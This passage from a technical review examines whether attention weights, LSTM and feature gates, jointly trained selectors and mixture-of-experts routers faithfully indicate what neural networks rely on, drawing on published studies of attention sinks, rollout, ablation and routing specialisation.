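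They also showed that a model's weights can be closer to unique without a loss of accuracy. A one-layer transformer classified 88.4% of IMDB reviews correctly when its key vectors had a single entry, compared with 80.3% when they had the usual 64. This removes one problem with reading the weights as explanations, but the hidden states still mix information from different words.

### Attention sinks

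Language models that generate text one token at a time put a surprising amount of attention on the first token, whatever it is. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) named this phenomenon the "attention sink" and attributed it to softmax. Softmax makes a head's attention weights add up to 1, so the weight must go somewhere even when no token is relevant, and every later position can attend to the first token.

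In a test of whether the meaning of the first tokens matters, the model Llama-2-13B read a book while keeping only the latest 1,024 tokens in memory. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, was 5,158. When the memory also kept the book's first four tokens, perplexity fell to 5.40. With four line breaks in their place, it was almost as low, at 5.60.

This result is a problem for ablation as well as for attention as a measure of importance. Removing the opening tokens does so much damage that they look like the most important in the book, yet replacing them with line breaks works nearly as well. The model depends on having something in that position to absorb attention.

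Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) reported in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt to Llama 405B went to the marker that opens the text. They also examined one head in the model Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the opening marker. The marker has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe the longest, so the head adds almost nothing unless the previous token is an apostrophe. Barbero and colleagues think attending to the marker is useful because it stops the hidden states from blending into one another. When they changed a single word of a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", the effect spread much further through Gemma if the marker was missing.

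The softmax explanation has good support. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that sinks did not form in models of up to a billion parameters that replaced softmax with a function whose weights need not sum to 1. Researchers disagree more about what a sink contains. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, defines sinks as uninformative tokens, but *BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent work arguing that they carry information about the whole input and that this information shapes the output. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the token from the heads that attend to it, since the model may need the token even if it could do without some of the heads.

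Leaving out the first token and rescaling the other weights removes the attention sink from a heatmap, but it also makes a nearly idle head look as though it focused on a particular word. If the sink had 80% of the attention, rescaling multiplies every other weight by five, so a word with a weight of 0.02 now has 0.10.

### Rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace attention back through the mixed hidden states to the words of the input. For each layer, they average the table of weights W over the heads and mix it half and half with the identity matrix I, which stands for the residual path:

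A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I

Multiplying these tables together, from the last layer down to the first, gives each input word a share of each final position.

In an example with two words and two layers, the second position gives 0.6 of its attention to the first and 0.4 to itself in both layers, while the first attends only to itself. After averaging with the residual path, the second position takes 0.3 from the first and 0.7 from itself. Over two layers, the first word's share at the second position is 0.3 from the upper layer plus 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 from the lower one, or 0.51 in total.

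The steps of this method assume that the residual path gets exactly half, that all heads count equally, that information travels in proportion to the weights regardless of the length of the value vectors, and that the feed-forward networks do nothing. The method also cannot show that an input counted against an output. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, make similar assumptions to trace influence through generated text, and they explain that negative influences would make such sums unstable and cancel information out.

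Rollout did well in its first test, on a small six-layer transformer that predicts whether a missing verb is singular or plural. Abnar and Zuidema blanked out one word at a time and ranked the words by the effect. The rank correlation with that ranking was 0.29 for raw attention in the last layer and 0.71 for rollout. But on a pre-trained model that classifies film reviews, where they ranked words by gradients instead, the correlations were 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout, so rollout was barely better and neither was much use. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) also points out that Abnar and Zuidema compared rollout only with raw attention, not with any established method for assigning relevance.

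Abnar and Zuidema warned that rollout would be biased towards the first tokens in models where each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Attention sinks worsen this bias. If every position gave 80% of its attention to the first token, that token would gain 40% of the remaining share at each layer and hold 99.4% of the total after ten layers.

Researchers still use rollout, sometimes with narrower claims about what it shows. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) specifies that its terms "information flow" and "influence" refer to what rollout computes, not to how the hidden states evolve.

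### The direction of an influence

Attention weights are never negative, so a heatmap of them can't show whether an input supported or opposed the model's answer. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) measured how often such heatmaps mislead about this. The test removes the input with the largest weight and checks whether the model becomes less confident in its answer, as it should if that input supported it. If confidence rises instead, the result counts as a violation.

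| Explanation | Yelp reviews | News topics | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Weight times size of gradient | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Weight times sign of gradient | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Weight times gradient | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

In roughly a third of cases, the input with the highest attention weight pushed the model away from its answer. For example, one review contained both "good service" and "horrible garbage". The model labeled it negative, but a heatmap that shades both phrases makes "good service" look like a reason for that label.

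Multiplying each attention weight by the length of the value vector didn't fix this, which makes sense because lengths are never negative. Multiplying it by the gradient of the answer with respect to the weight nearly did, but much of the explanation then comes from the gradient.

This study used LSTMs and convolutional networks for text, and transformers only for questions about images. Violations became more common as Liu and colleagues added layers to the text models, so there is little reason to expect deep transformers to do better. They also found that the usual tests of faithfulness did not detect these errors, because the tests score many inputs together, which can hide a mistake about the top one.

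### Learning which heads to trust

If heads do different things, averaging their attention weights loses information. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) gives an example in which Phi-3.5-mini reads a report of a football game and answers a question about a kicker's shortest field goal. One head attends to "27", "21" and "25", the distances mentioned in the answer. Two others attend to seemingly unrelated parts of the report.

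Their method, AT2, learns how far to rely on each head. The score of a source s, which can be a sentence or a single token of the text that the model was given, is

score(s) = Σ_h θ_h a_h(s)

where the sum runs over every head in every layer, a_h(s) is the attention that head h paid to the source while the model wrote its answer, and θ_h is that head's coefficient. To find the coefficients, they took 2,000 examples and, 32 times for each, hid a random half or so of the sources and recorded how probable the original answer still was. They then chose the coefficients that best predicted these effects. This costs about 64,000 runs of the model, but only once. Scoring a new answer takes less than half the time of a single run.

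On every model tested, AT2 predicted the effects of removing sources better than averaged attention or gradients did. It roughly matched a method that runs dozens of fresh ablations for each answer, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention did badly. Coefficients learned from general-purpose examples worked about as well as those learned on the task itself. Attention weights evidently contain a good deal of information about what a model uses, and plain averaging loses much of it.

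Calibration against ablation also gives AT2 scores a definite meaning, which raw attention weights lack. A score predicts how much removing a sentence will hurt the answer relative to removing others, and anyone can check this by removing the sentences. The prediction can still be wrong. Scores are additive, so if two sentences state the same fact and the model needs only one, no pair of scores can predict both that removing either one does little and that removing both does a lot. Cohen-Wang and colleagues define influence as the effect of removal, so any problems with ablation also apply to AT2.

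### From viewing heads to changing them

Early studies of transformers mostly looked at attention heads. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes how researchers found heads in BERT that seemed to link verbs to their objects or pronouns to the people they refer to. These patterns show where a head attends, but not whether the rest of the model uses its output.

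Researchers can test whether an attention head matters by removing it. When Michel and colleagues did this for BERT's 144 heads in 2019, most made little difference, and the heads with the largest average weights were not necessarily the ones that mattered. In the same year, Voita and colleagues found that heads with high weights on neighbouring words were among the least important, while heads that handled rare words had lower weights and proved essential. Kadem and Zheng caution that other heads can make up for a missing one, and that setting a head's output to zero may put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use. Some researchers therefore substitute the head's average output. Even without these problems, the test shows only whether the head matters, not whether the word it attended to does.

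In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (July 2026), Dangal and Shakya changed the attention weights. They suspected that articles, prepositions and punctuation help a model retain earlier context, so they added a constant to the scores of those tokens before softmax, in every head of every layer. Attention to them rose by 16% to 24%. If these tokens are useful because of the attention they receive, the models should have lost less context with distance.

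The models mostly did not improve. GPT-2 and a LLaMA model with about 1 billion parameters showed no significant improvement. OPT-1.3B improved by an average of 1.6 percentage points at distances of 10 to 30 tokens but got slightly worse beyond 40. A LLaMA model with 3 billion parameters got worse by up to 5 points, but that result comes from only two runs. Inserting extra commas at clause boundaries did help some of the models. Dangal and Shakya conclude that such tokens matter because of the computation in their hidden states, not because of the attention they receive.

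That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. The rise in attention was small in absolute terms, from about 0.011 to 0.013 or 0.014 per position. The researchers confirmed it only at a distance of five tokens, but many of the null results were at distances of 40 to 90 tokens. All the models were also small by current standards and had not been trained to follow instructions.

They also argue that how quickly attention falls with distance doesn't predict how well a model retrieves facts, but their own figures suggest otherwise. At 80 tokens, attention had fallen least in OPT-1.3B, which ranked the right name first in 84% of trials, and most in GPT-2, which did so in 10%. The smaller LLaMA model was in between on both measures. Results within each of the two larger models in this test support their view better, because retrieval improved with distance even as attention fell, although the spacing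 between the facts also changed.

Intervening equally on every head is also similar to averaging the heads, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues had shown can hide a lot. Kadem and Zheng report that researchers have suppressed toxic outputs by intervening on selected heads. The null results are therefore evidence against treating a model's average attention as the cause of its behaviour, but they don't rule out that particular heads have a large effect.

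## Gates and learned feature weights

Attention weights sum to 1, so one can grow only if others shrink. Each gate has its own value, usually between 0 and 1, and many networks can open or close all their gates at once.

The best-known gates are those of the LSTM, which carries a memory vector c from each step of a sequence to the next. In the version now in general use, the network computes three vectors of gates at each step from the current input and its previous hidden state, and applies them like this:

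c_t = f_t ⊙ c_{t−1} + i_t ⊙ c̃_t

h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t)

Here ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, c̃_t is new content computed from the current input, and h_t is the new hidden state. The forget gate f_t sets how much of the old memory is kept, the input gate i_t sets how much new content is added, and the output gate o_t sets how much of the memory reaches the rest of the network. A memory entry keeps 37% of its value after 100 steps if its forget gate stays at 0.99, but less than 0.1% after ten steps if the gate stays at 0.5.

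A forget gate near 1 means that the network is preserving an entry in its memory, but that entry may not affect the answer. Its value may be close to zero, the output gate may be closed, or later layers may not use it.

### Gates on input features

Gates on the inputs look easier to interpret, because inputs have names such as "age" or "rainfall". The network multiplies each feature x_j by a gate g_j and passes on the products. People usually take a larger gate to mean that the feature is more important.

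The Temporal Fusion Transformer, a forecasting model, has a layer of this kind. At each time step, a small separate network turns each variable j into a vector ξ_j, and the layer computes the sum Σ_j v_j ξ_j, where the weights v_j come from a softmax over all the variables. *Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting* collects these weights over a test set and presents them as variable importance. In forecasts of shop sales, past sales had a median weight of 0.324 among the past inputs, and the day of the week had 0.007. The paper also replaced the layer's input-dependent weights with fixed ones, which raised one measure of forecast error by about 4% on average. This shows that the layer is useful, but not that variables with larger weights matter more.

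*TabNet* (Arık and Pfister, 2019) introduced a neural network for tabular data that works in several steps. Each step has a mask, a set of weights over the features that add up to 1. The masks come from sparsemax, a relative of softmax that can give weights of exactly zero. Arık and Pfister score each feature's importance by adding up its mask values across the steps, giving more weight to steps with larger outputs. *InterpreTabNet* (2024) argues that there is no obvious way to reconcile masks that spread their weight over the same features in different steps, and trains the masks to overlap less.

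In other models, the gates are the same for every input. *GRAFT* (2026), which predicts survival times, describes its shared gates as learning "population-level feature importance". In *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)*, Iacus, Qi and colleagues (2025) forecast deaths in armed conflicts from 123 predictors per country and interpret the predictors with the largest gates as the selected features. They also set individual gates to zero and measure how much the forecasts get worse.

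### Different gates, same function

Suppose a model has two features and computes

y = 1 × (0.9 x₁) + 9 × (0.1 x₂)

If two features, x₁ and x₂, have gates of 0.9 and 0.1, and the next layer's weights for them are 1 and 9, the result is 0.9 x₁ + 0.9 x₂. Both features have the same effect on the output, although one gate is nine times as large as the other. Swapping the two gates with each other, and the two weights with each other, gives the same function. Better training can't fix this, because for any model that predicts perfectly, another model with different gates predicts equally well. The problem remains however complicated the rest of the network is, as long as it begins by multiplying the gated features by learned weights, as most networks do.

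Liu, Li and colleagues (2017) described this problem for image classifiers in *Learning Efficient Convolutional Networks through Network Slimming*. They multiplied each channel (one of the parallel signals in a layer) by a learned factor, then deleted the channels with small factors. They pointed out that such factors mean little on their own, because training can shrink a factor and enlarge the neighbouring weights without changing the network's output. They therefore used the factors in batch normalization, which first brings every channel to a standard size. The weights before the factor then can't compensate for it, but the weights after it still can.

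A penalty on large gates doesn't solve the problem either. The loss Iacus and colleagues give for their conflict model penalizes the gates but not the weights that follow them, so halving a gate and doubling the weights after it lowers the penalty without changing the forecast. Softmax makes exact compensation harder because the softmax weights must add up to 1 for every input. But in the sales forecasts these weights hardly varied (80% of those for past sales were between 0.304 and 0.353), and when they are nearly constant, changing the lengths of the vectors ξ_j can almost compensate for them.

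Some conclusions from gate values hold even if the gates and later weights are rescaled. If a feature's gate is 0.2 for one patient and 0.8 for another, the network lets through four times as large a fraction of that feature's value for the second patient, because the later weights are the same for both. A gate of exactly zero also blocks its feature whatever the later weights are. Arık and Pfister go further and argue that if each step of TabNet were linear, a feature's mask value would correspond to its importance, but the importance would then be the mask value times the weight that follows.

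Related inputs can also make the weights misleading. *Efficacy of Temporal Fusion Transformers for Runoff Simulation* (2025), a study of river flow, gives the model rainfall figures from three sources, Daymet, Maurer and NLDAS, and infers from the weights that Daymet is generally the most important. All three measure the same rain, so the model could divide the weight among them in many ways. *OmniTFT* (2025), which forecasts the vital signs of intensive care patients, warns that closely related inputs can split the selection weight, so each variable may have a small weight even when the group matters a great deal.

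### Selectors that encode the answer

Gates that can only be 0 or 1 avoid the rescaling problem. One network, the selector, takes the whole input and picks a few features. A second network, the predictor, predicts the answer from only those features. The selected features seem to be a complete explanation, since the predictor received nothing else.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, showed that this fails when the two networks train together. They used an existing method, L2X, to classify images of handwritten digits, with a selector that could pass on just one of the 784 pixels. The predictor was right 96.0% of the time, compared with 97.8% for a network that used the whole image. One pixel's value can't contain that much information about a digit. The selector recognizes the digit and picks a pixel whose position encodes it, and the predictor learns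 the code, so the highlighted pixel isn't evidence for the answer.

Jethani and colleagues proved that if the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as labels, a selector penalized for each feature it picks does best by picking at most one. To detect selectors that encode the label in their choice of features, they trained a separate evaluator on images with a random half of the pixels hidden, so that the choice of pixels carried no information about the digit. Given L2X's single pixels, the evaluator was right 11.4% of the time, which is about chance. Almost none of its training images had so few visible pixels, which may have lowered the score a little, but the problem also appeared with larger selections. In a test of recognizing enlarged hearts on chest X-rays, L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% to 54.0% when the evaluator made the predictions.

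Joint training can also hide a feature that determines which others matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. If troponin is abnormal, a heart scan may be the best guide to a patient's risk of death, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be better. A selector can use troponin to choose which image to pass to the predictor without passing on troponin itself. In an artificial dataset with such a switching feature, L2X selected it for only 24.3% of examples, although it mattered for all of them. When Jethani and colleagues trained the predictor on random selections instead of the selector's own, the selector picked that feature every time.

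TabNet could have the same problem, because it computes its first mask from all the features. A feature could have a weight of zero and still affect which other features get weight.

Selection can also go wrong without any code. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) describes a selector that starts by choosing the less informative of two sentences. The predictor learns to use that sentence and does badly when given the other one, so training doesn't push the selector to switch. The selection would accurately show which sentence the predictor used, but not which sentence is more informative. Tests of gates often don't clearly separate these two questions.

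### A test on simulated brain signals

Deshmukh, Brenner and colleagues (2026), in *Gate-Based Feature Importance in Simulation-Based Inference for EEG*, compared gates with the effect of leaving features out. They simulated EEG recordings, which measure the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, using a standard mathematical model of a small region of cortex. They therefore knew the true values of the model's parameters. A network then estimated four of these parameters, including the strength of the connections between groups of neurons, from three seconds of noisy signal at five electrodes.

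The network took seven summary features of the signal as input, each rescaled to a common spread. A small additional network, trained jointly with the rest of the model, computed one gate per feature for each simulated recording. One version used independent gates and the other used softmax gates. Each feature's importance score was the gate times the feature's absolute value, averaged over recordings.

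For comparison, they left out one feature at a time, retrained the network from scratch, and recorded the drop in R², which measures how well the estimates match the true values (1 is perfect). They did all this with nine random seeds.

| Feature | Drop in R² without it | Rank by drop | Rank by independent gate | Rank by softmax gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total signal power | 0.210 | 1 | 7 | 6 |
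| Kurtosis | 0.042 | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| Skewness | 0.041 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Hjorth complexity | 0.041 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Hjorth mobility | 0.031 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Dominant frequency | 0.012 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Spectral slope | 0.002 | 7 | 5 | 3 |

Total signal power was by far the most important feature when measured by retraining, but it ranked last or second to last by the gates. The rank correlation between the two measures averaged −0.61 for independent gates and −0.56 for softmax gates, and it was negative for all nine seeds. These results are worse than the weak positive correlations that Jain and Wallace found for attention. Poor model performance doesn't explain the negative correlations, since R² was 0.791 without gates, 0.792 with independent gates and 0.761 with softmax gates.

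The result for signal power is convincing because R² was only about 0.58 without that feature, so a gated network that reached 0.792 must have used the information in it. The later layers may have amplified the feature after a small gate reduced it, as in the rescaling example. Some of the information may instead have come through the other gates, because the small network computed every gate from all seven features. Deshmukh and colleagues say their study doesn't establish what the gates tracked.

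The negative correlation across all seven features is weaker evidence. It shrank to −0.30 and −0.21 when calculated from the gate values alone, without multiplying them by the size of the feature. Redundancy may also contribute to the correlation, because the two features that the gates ranked highest, dominant frequency and Hjorth mobility, both measure roughly how fast the signal oscillates. A network retrained without one can use the other, so both would look unimportant even if the original network relied on them heavily. Deshmukh and colleagues also ran only one set of retraining experiments, not one for each type of gate, so at least one gated network was compared with results from a network of a different design.

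The study covers one simulated system with seven features, and Deshmukh and colleagues leave open whether the disagreement would persist with real recordings. They describe the gates as unfaithful but call them plausible because the rankings were consistent across seeds and fairly similar between the two types of gate. But consistent rankings do not make the gates plausible in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, which is convincing to people, and the researchers did not ask anyone whether the gates were convincing.

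### Evidence in favour of gates

TabNet's masks have done well in tests where the relevant features are known. Arık and Pfister used artificial datasets with 11 features, only some of which determined the label. In one, the label depended on features 3 to 6, and the masks were almost entirely zero for the rest. In another, feature 11 determined whether features 1 and 2 or features 3 to 6 mattered. TabNet gave weight to feature 11 as well as to the right groups, although L2X usually missed this kind of switch. So the failures that Jethani and colleagues described are not inevitable. However, the masks came from models trained on 10 million examples, far more than a typical hospital or business has. Arık and Pfister used that many because it gave sharper masks than the 10,000 examples they used to measure accuracy.

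The evidence from real data is harder to interpret. Odor alone is enough to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones with over 98.5% accuracy. TabNet gave odor 43% of the total importance, while three other methods gave it less than 30%, but the correct share is unknown. In a task of predicting income from census data, TabNet and the widely used method SHAP both ranked age first. Across all 12 features, the two rankings that Arık and Pfister list have a correlation of about 0.64, and marital status is second for SHAP but ninth for TabNet. Deshmukh and colleagues cite a less favourable result from a survey by Borisov and colleagues, in which learned masks and attention scores agreed little with a version of SHAP on the same dataset.

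Joseph and Raj (2022), in *GANDALF*, tested gates by deleting features. Their network for tabular data refines a hidden state H over several stages:

H_n = (1 − z_n) ⊙ H_{n−1} + z_n ⊙ H̃_n

The gate z_n controls how much the new content H̃_n replaces the old state. Each stage has a mask over the features, and a feature's importance is the sum of its mask values. Joseph and Raj replaced features with random noise, one after another, without retraining the network. Performance dropped sharply when they started with the features with the highest importance, and more slowly when they started with the lowest.

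This is direct evidence about the trained network, and it is better than any evidence the Temporal Fusion Transformer paper gives for its weights. But it mainly shows that the ranking is better than its reverse, and a ranking with many mistakes could pass that test. The network also applies the masks only when it computes its gates. It computes the new content H̃_n from the unmasked features, so a feature whose mask value is zero at every stage can still affect the output.

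Joseph and Raj also found that GANDALF's ranking of features agreed better with two established measures of importance, GradientSHAP and DeepLIFT, than did the ranking from XGBoost, a popular method based on decision trees. But those measures need a differentiable network, so Joseph and Raj presumably applied them to GANDALF and not to XGBoost, which would give GANDALF's ranking an advantage.

Liu and colleagues found some practical evidence in image classifiers that small factors mark channels a network can do without. After they deleted the 70% of channels with the smallest factors from one network and trained it further, its error rate fell from 6.34% to 6.20%. However, the further training may have made up for the loss of some useful channels.

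### Removing features with and without retraining

The deletion tests in GANDALF and the EEG study measured different things, although their results seem to conflict. Joseph and Raj altered the inputs to a trained network, which tests whether that network depends on a feature. Deshmukh and colleagues trained new networks without the feature, which tests whether the task requires it.

The answers can differ for rainfall data. A trained model of river flow might rely mostly on the Daymet dataset, so replacing the Daymet figures with noise would ruin its forecasts. But a new model trained without Daymet could use the Maurer and NLDAS datasets and do almost as well. Someone who wants to know why the existing model predicted a flood needs the result of the noise test, but a decision about which rainfall data to buy should depend on how well the new model does.

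The main argument for retraining is that altered inputs can be unlike anything the network has seen, a point Madsen and colleagues also made in their tests of attention. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in photographs with a constant colour. An image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% on the original photographs to 0.5% on the altered ones. New classifiers trained on the altered photographs reached 63.53%, so most of the drop came from the original classifier's unfamiliarity with such images rather than missing information.

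Joseph and Raj decided against retraining because the new model may work differently from the one they wanted to explain. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and one of their examples illustrates it. They fitted a linear model to 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label, and then removed features using a ranking that put the other 12 first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held up until they started removing the four informative features. They conclude that the test without retraining wrongly gave a terrible ranking a good score. But all 16 features shared a source of noise, and the best linear fit uses the 12 uninformative features to subtract that noise from the other four. The fitted model therefore did depend on those 12, even though a new model could be accurate without them.

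Retraining also fails to expose a selector that encodes the answer in its choice of features. Jethani and colleagues point out that if the selector always marks a 7 with the same pixel, a new network trained on its selections can learn this code just as the old predictor did. Their evaluator avoids the problem because it is trained only on random selections.

Gates can be read directly from a trained model, while retraining requires a new model for every feature. For small models this saves little time. All 90 training runs in the EEG study took about five hours on a laptop. Deshmukh and colleagues chose to retrain rather than mask features, but masking signal power in the trained gated networks would have taken a few more minutes and directly tested whether those networks depended on it.

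## What a router's choice of expert says about the input

Unlike a gate, which scales a signal, a router selects which sub-networks run. In a mixture-of-experts model, these sub-networks, called experts, replace the feed-forward network in a transformer layer, and the router picks a few of them for each token. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) describes a model with 32 layers, each with eight experts, two of which run for any given token. The model has 47 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion per token.

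The router is usually just a learned matrix W. Multiplying it by the token's hidden state x gives a score, or logit, for each expert. The router keeps the k highest logits, softmax turns them into weights, and the layer adds up the weighted outputs of the chosen experts:

g = softmax(top-k(W x))

y = Σ_i g_i E_i(x)

Here E_i(x) is the output of expert i, and g_i is zero for every expert outside the top k. Some models apply softmax to all the logits before choosing the top k experts.

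Suppose four experts have logits of 2.00, 1.90, 1.89 and −1, and the router keeps the two highest. Experts 1 and 2 run, with weights of about 0.52 and 0.48. If the third logit rises by only 0.02, to 1.91, expert 3 replaces expert 2, and nearly half the weight goes to a different network. Experts 3 and 4 both had a weight of zero before the change, so a list of the chosen experts wouldn't show that expert 3 was much closer to running.

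### Load balancing

Without load balancing, routers tend to overuse a few experts. *OLMoE* (2024), which introduced an open model with 64 experts per layer and eight active per token, reports a training run without it. At first, the router in the first layer sent every token to the same expert. It later began to use another, but the rest stayed almost unused while still taking up memory.

The usual remedy is a load-balancing loss, which *Switch Transformers* (2021) simplified into the form that is now common. With N experts, it is

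L = N Σ_i f_i P_i

where f_i is the fraction of the tokens in a batch that go to expert i, and P_i is the average probability that the router gives that expert. With four experts and one choice per token, a perfectly even spread gives a loss of 1, and sending everything to one expert gives a loss of up to 4. Training multiplies this number by a small factor, often 0.01, and adds it to the ordinary loss. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) warns that the balancing has too little effect if the factor is too low and can make the model worse at its main task if it is too high.

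A router's choices partly reflect the need to spread work across experts. The router may have learned to send a token to one expert because the others already had enough tokens, even if one of them would have handled it slightly better.

Load balancing interferes less with specialisation when the load only has to be even over a large batch of mixed texts, because the mathematical tokens can go to a few experts while other texts use the rest. If the load must be even within each text, a page of mathematics has to use all the experts about equally, and none of them can be devoted to mathematics. The language model DeepSeek-V3 mostly balances over batches. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the model adds a bias to each expert's score before choosing, raising it for experts that have had fewer tokens than average and lowering it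 for those that have had more. DeepSeek-V3 also keeps a very weak balancing loss within each text.

### Do experts have subjects?

In most mixture-of-experts models, nobody assigns subjects to the experts, and any specialisation has to emerge during training. The popular view is still that each expert has a subject, so the router's choice shows how the model classifies the input's subject. *Self-MoE* (2024), whose developers built each expert for a particular domain, found that its router sent coding tasks to the coding expert and knowledge tasks mostly to the knowledge expert, and concluded that this makes the system's decisions "interpretable and trustworthy".

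The early evidence, from 2024, was mixed. Jiang and colleagues counted how often Mixtral used each expert on different parts of the Pile, a large collection of texts. To their surprise, the distribution was almost the same for physics and mathematics papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers. Only a set of computer-generated mathematics problems differed slightly. Routing seemed to follow syntax more than topic. For instance, the indentation in computer code always went to the same experts. Neighbouring tokens also shared experts more often than expected by chance. In the middle layer, they had the same first choice about a quarter of the time, rather than the expected 12.5%.

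*OLMoE*, by contrast, found that experts in its own model did specialise. One expert in the first layer received nearly 100% of the tokens from arXiv, a repository of scientific papers, compared with the 12.5% expected by chance. Some experts in a middle layer had recognisable vocabularies, such as words for religion, family members, or days and sporting events. The paper suggests that Mixtral's experts specialised less because they probably started as copies of one network. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) compared two models with 16 billion parameters and found more specialisation across three domains of the Pile in the one trained without a balancing loss.

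The 100% is the share of arXiv tokens that went to the expert, not the share of the expert's tokens that came from arXiv. If arXiv supplied 2% of all tokens and the expert processed 12.5% of all tokens, only 16% of the expert's tokens would come from arXiv. The router sends arXiv tokens to this expert disproportionately often, but calling it the science expert would leave out most of the text it processes.

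Tools still present routing by subject. *MoEXViz* (2026), an interactive visualisation, compares the most active experts on prompts from six domains. In the last layer of the OLMoE model, six of the top eight experts differ between biomedical and legal prompts, but two random sets of eight experts out of 64 would differ in seven on average. A more useful baseline would be the number that differ between two sets of biomedical prompts. *MoEXViz* has only five prompts per domain and acknowledges that the finding is not statistically established.

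### Similar hidden states, similar logits

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, argue that specialisation comes from the hidden states and not from the router. Because the router only multiplies by a matrix, it can't give very different logits to two hidden states that are nearly the same. For hidden states h_i and h_j, they proved that

‖W h_i − W h_j‖ ≤ ‖W Π‖ · ‖Π(h_i − h_j)‖ + ‖W(I − Π)(h_i − h_j)‖

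The double bars measure length, and Π keeps only the main directions in which the hidden states in a dataset vary. ‖W Π‖ is the most the router can stretch a difference in those directions. The last term covers all other directions and is small when the main ones account for nearly all the variation. If ‖W Π‖ is 2 and two hidden states differ by 0.005 in the main directions, their logits differ by at most about 0.01 in total.

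Wang and colleagues conclude that similar hidden states must activate similar experts, but their bound applies only to the logits, not to which experts are chosen. When two experts have logits of 1.90 and 1.89, a total change of 0.01 can be enough to swap their order. One of their experiments suggests that such swaps happen often. When they kept only the 1,200 of 2,048 directions in which hidden states varied most, the expert with the highest logit usually stayed the same, but more than 40% of tokens got a different expert in sixth place. A router's first choice is therefore a more reliable basis for interpretation than its lower ones.

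The bound also doesn't imply that tokens with similar logits have similar hidden states. When Wang and colleagues compared pairs of tokens in five models, similar hidden states always had similar logits, but very different hidden states sometimes did too. This can happen because most of the hidden state has no effect on the router's output. In Mixtral, the router computes eight numbers from a hidden state with 4,096 entries, so at least 4,088 independent directions don't affect the choice.

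The same pattern appeared for whole texts. Among 100 web texts and 100 mathematical texts, those with similar average hidden states used similar experts, and hidden states were less similar between the two groups than within each. Texts from different domains have different hidden states, so the router chooses different experts for them. This explains how OLMoE and DeepSeek-V3 could show specialisation by domain without a router that sorts by subject.

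Load balancing can make a router's choice of expert less sensitive to what all tokens have in common. Wang and colleagues model each hidden state as μ + ξ_i, where μ is common to all tokens and ξ_i is particular to one. A large μ would push every token towards the same experts. They proved that when a router is close to the minimum of a simplified balancing loss, μ adds the same amount to every expert's logit, which changes neither the ranking nor the softmax weights. The proof assumes small logits and a router trained only to balance load, so they expect real routers to reduce μ's effect without eliminating it.

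They observed this damping in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The hidden states of different tokens grew more alike with depth, but after layer 11 the router logits did not. Trinity-Mini, which was trained without a balancing loss, showed no damping. But its hidden states didn't grow more alike with depth, and its developers used a different training algorithm, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the balancing loss.

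If a batch contains only mathematical texts, they all share the features that make them mathematical, so balancing pushes the router to ignore those features. Wang and colleagues think this kind of effect may explain why Qiu and colleagues found in 2025 that experts did not specialise by topic when balancing was applied over small batches.

### Patterns that resisted interpretation

Wang and colleagues found that routing often went against what people would expect, even given this account of the mechanism. They took solutions that 60 language models had written to 30 competition mathematics problems, ran them through three mixture-of-experts models, and identified the experts that did 80% of the work on each solution. If two solutions each relied on 20 experts and had 15 in common, they would share 15 of the 25 experts used in total, an overlap of 60%. Solutions to the same problem by different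 models overlapped by about 60% on average. Solutions to different problems by the same model overlapped about as much, and repeated solutions to one problem by the same model overlapped far more.

So the source of a solution affected the routing about as much as the problem did. The texts were all competition mathematics, and routing may still differ between, for example, mathematics and law. But people can't infer from the overlap in routing that two texts deal with the same problem.

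Routing on a prompt also failed to predict routing on the answer. Wang and colleagues gave the model Ling-mini pairs of prompts, such as requests to explain one concept in plain or in mathematical language. The model routed both prompts in a pair to almost the same experts, but once it began to write, the similarity in routing sometimes stayed high and sometimes fell sharply.

The later layers of gpt-oss-20b sent even unrelated prompts to the same experts. A difficult exam question and an encyclopedia passage about Wimbledon had nearly identical routing until the model started to answer the question. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because gpt-oss-20b opens its replies with the same few tokens whatever the prompt, so its last layers are already preparing the same output. The effect was weaker when they removed the formatting that marks a prompt as part of a chat, and a model that doesn't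 write out its reasoning showed no comparable effect. The pattern may therefore be limited to some models, but in those models, routing in late layers may reflect what the model is about to write rather than what it has read.

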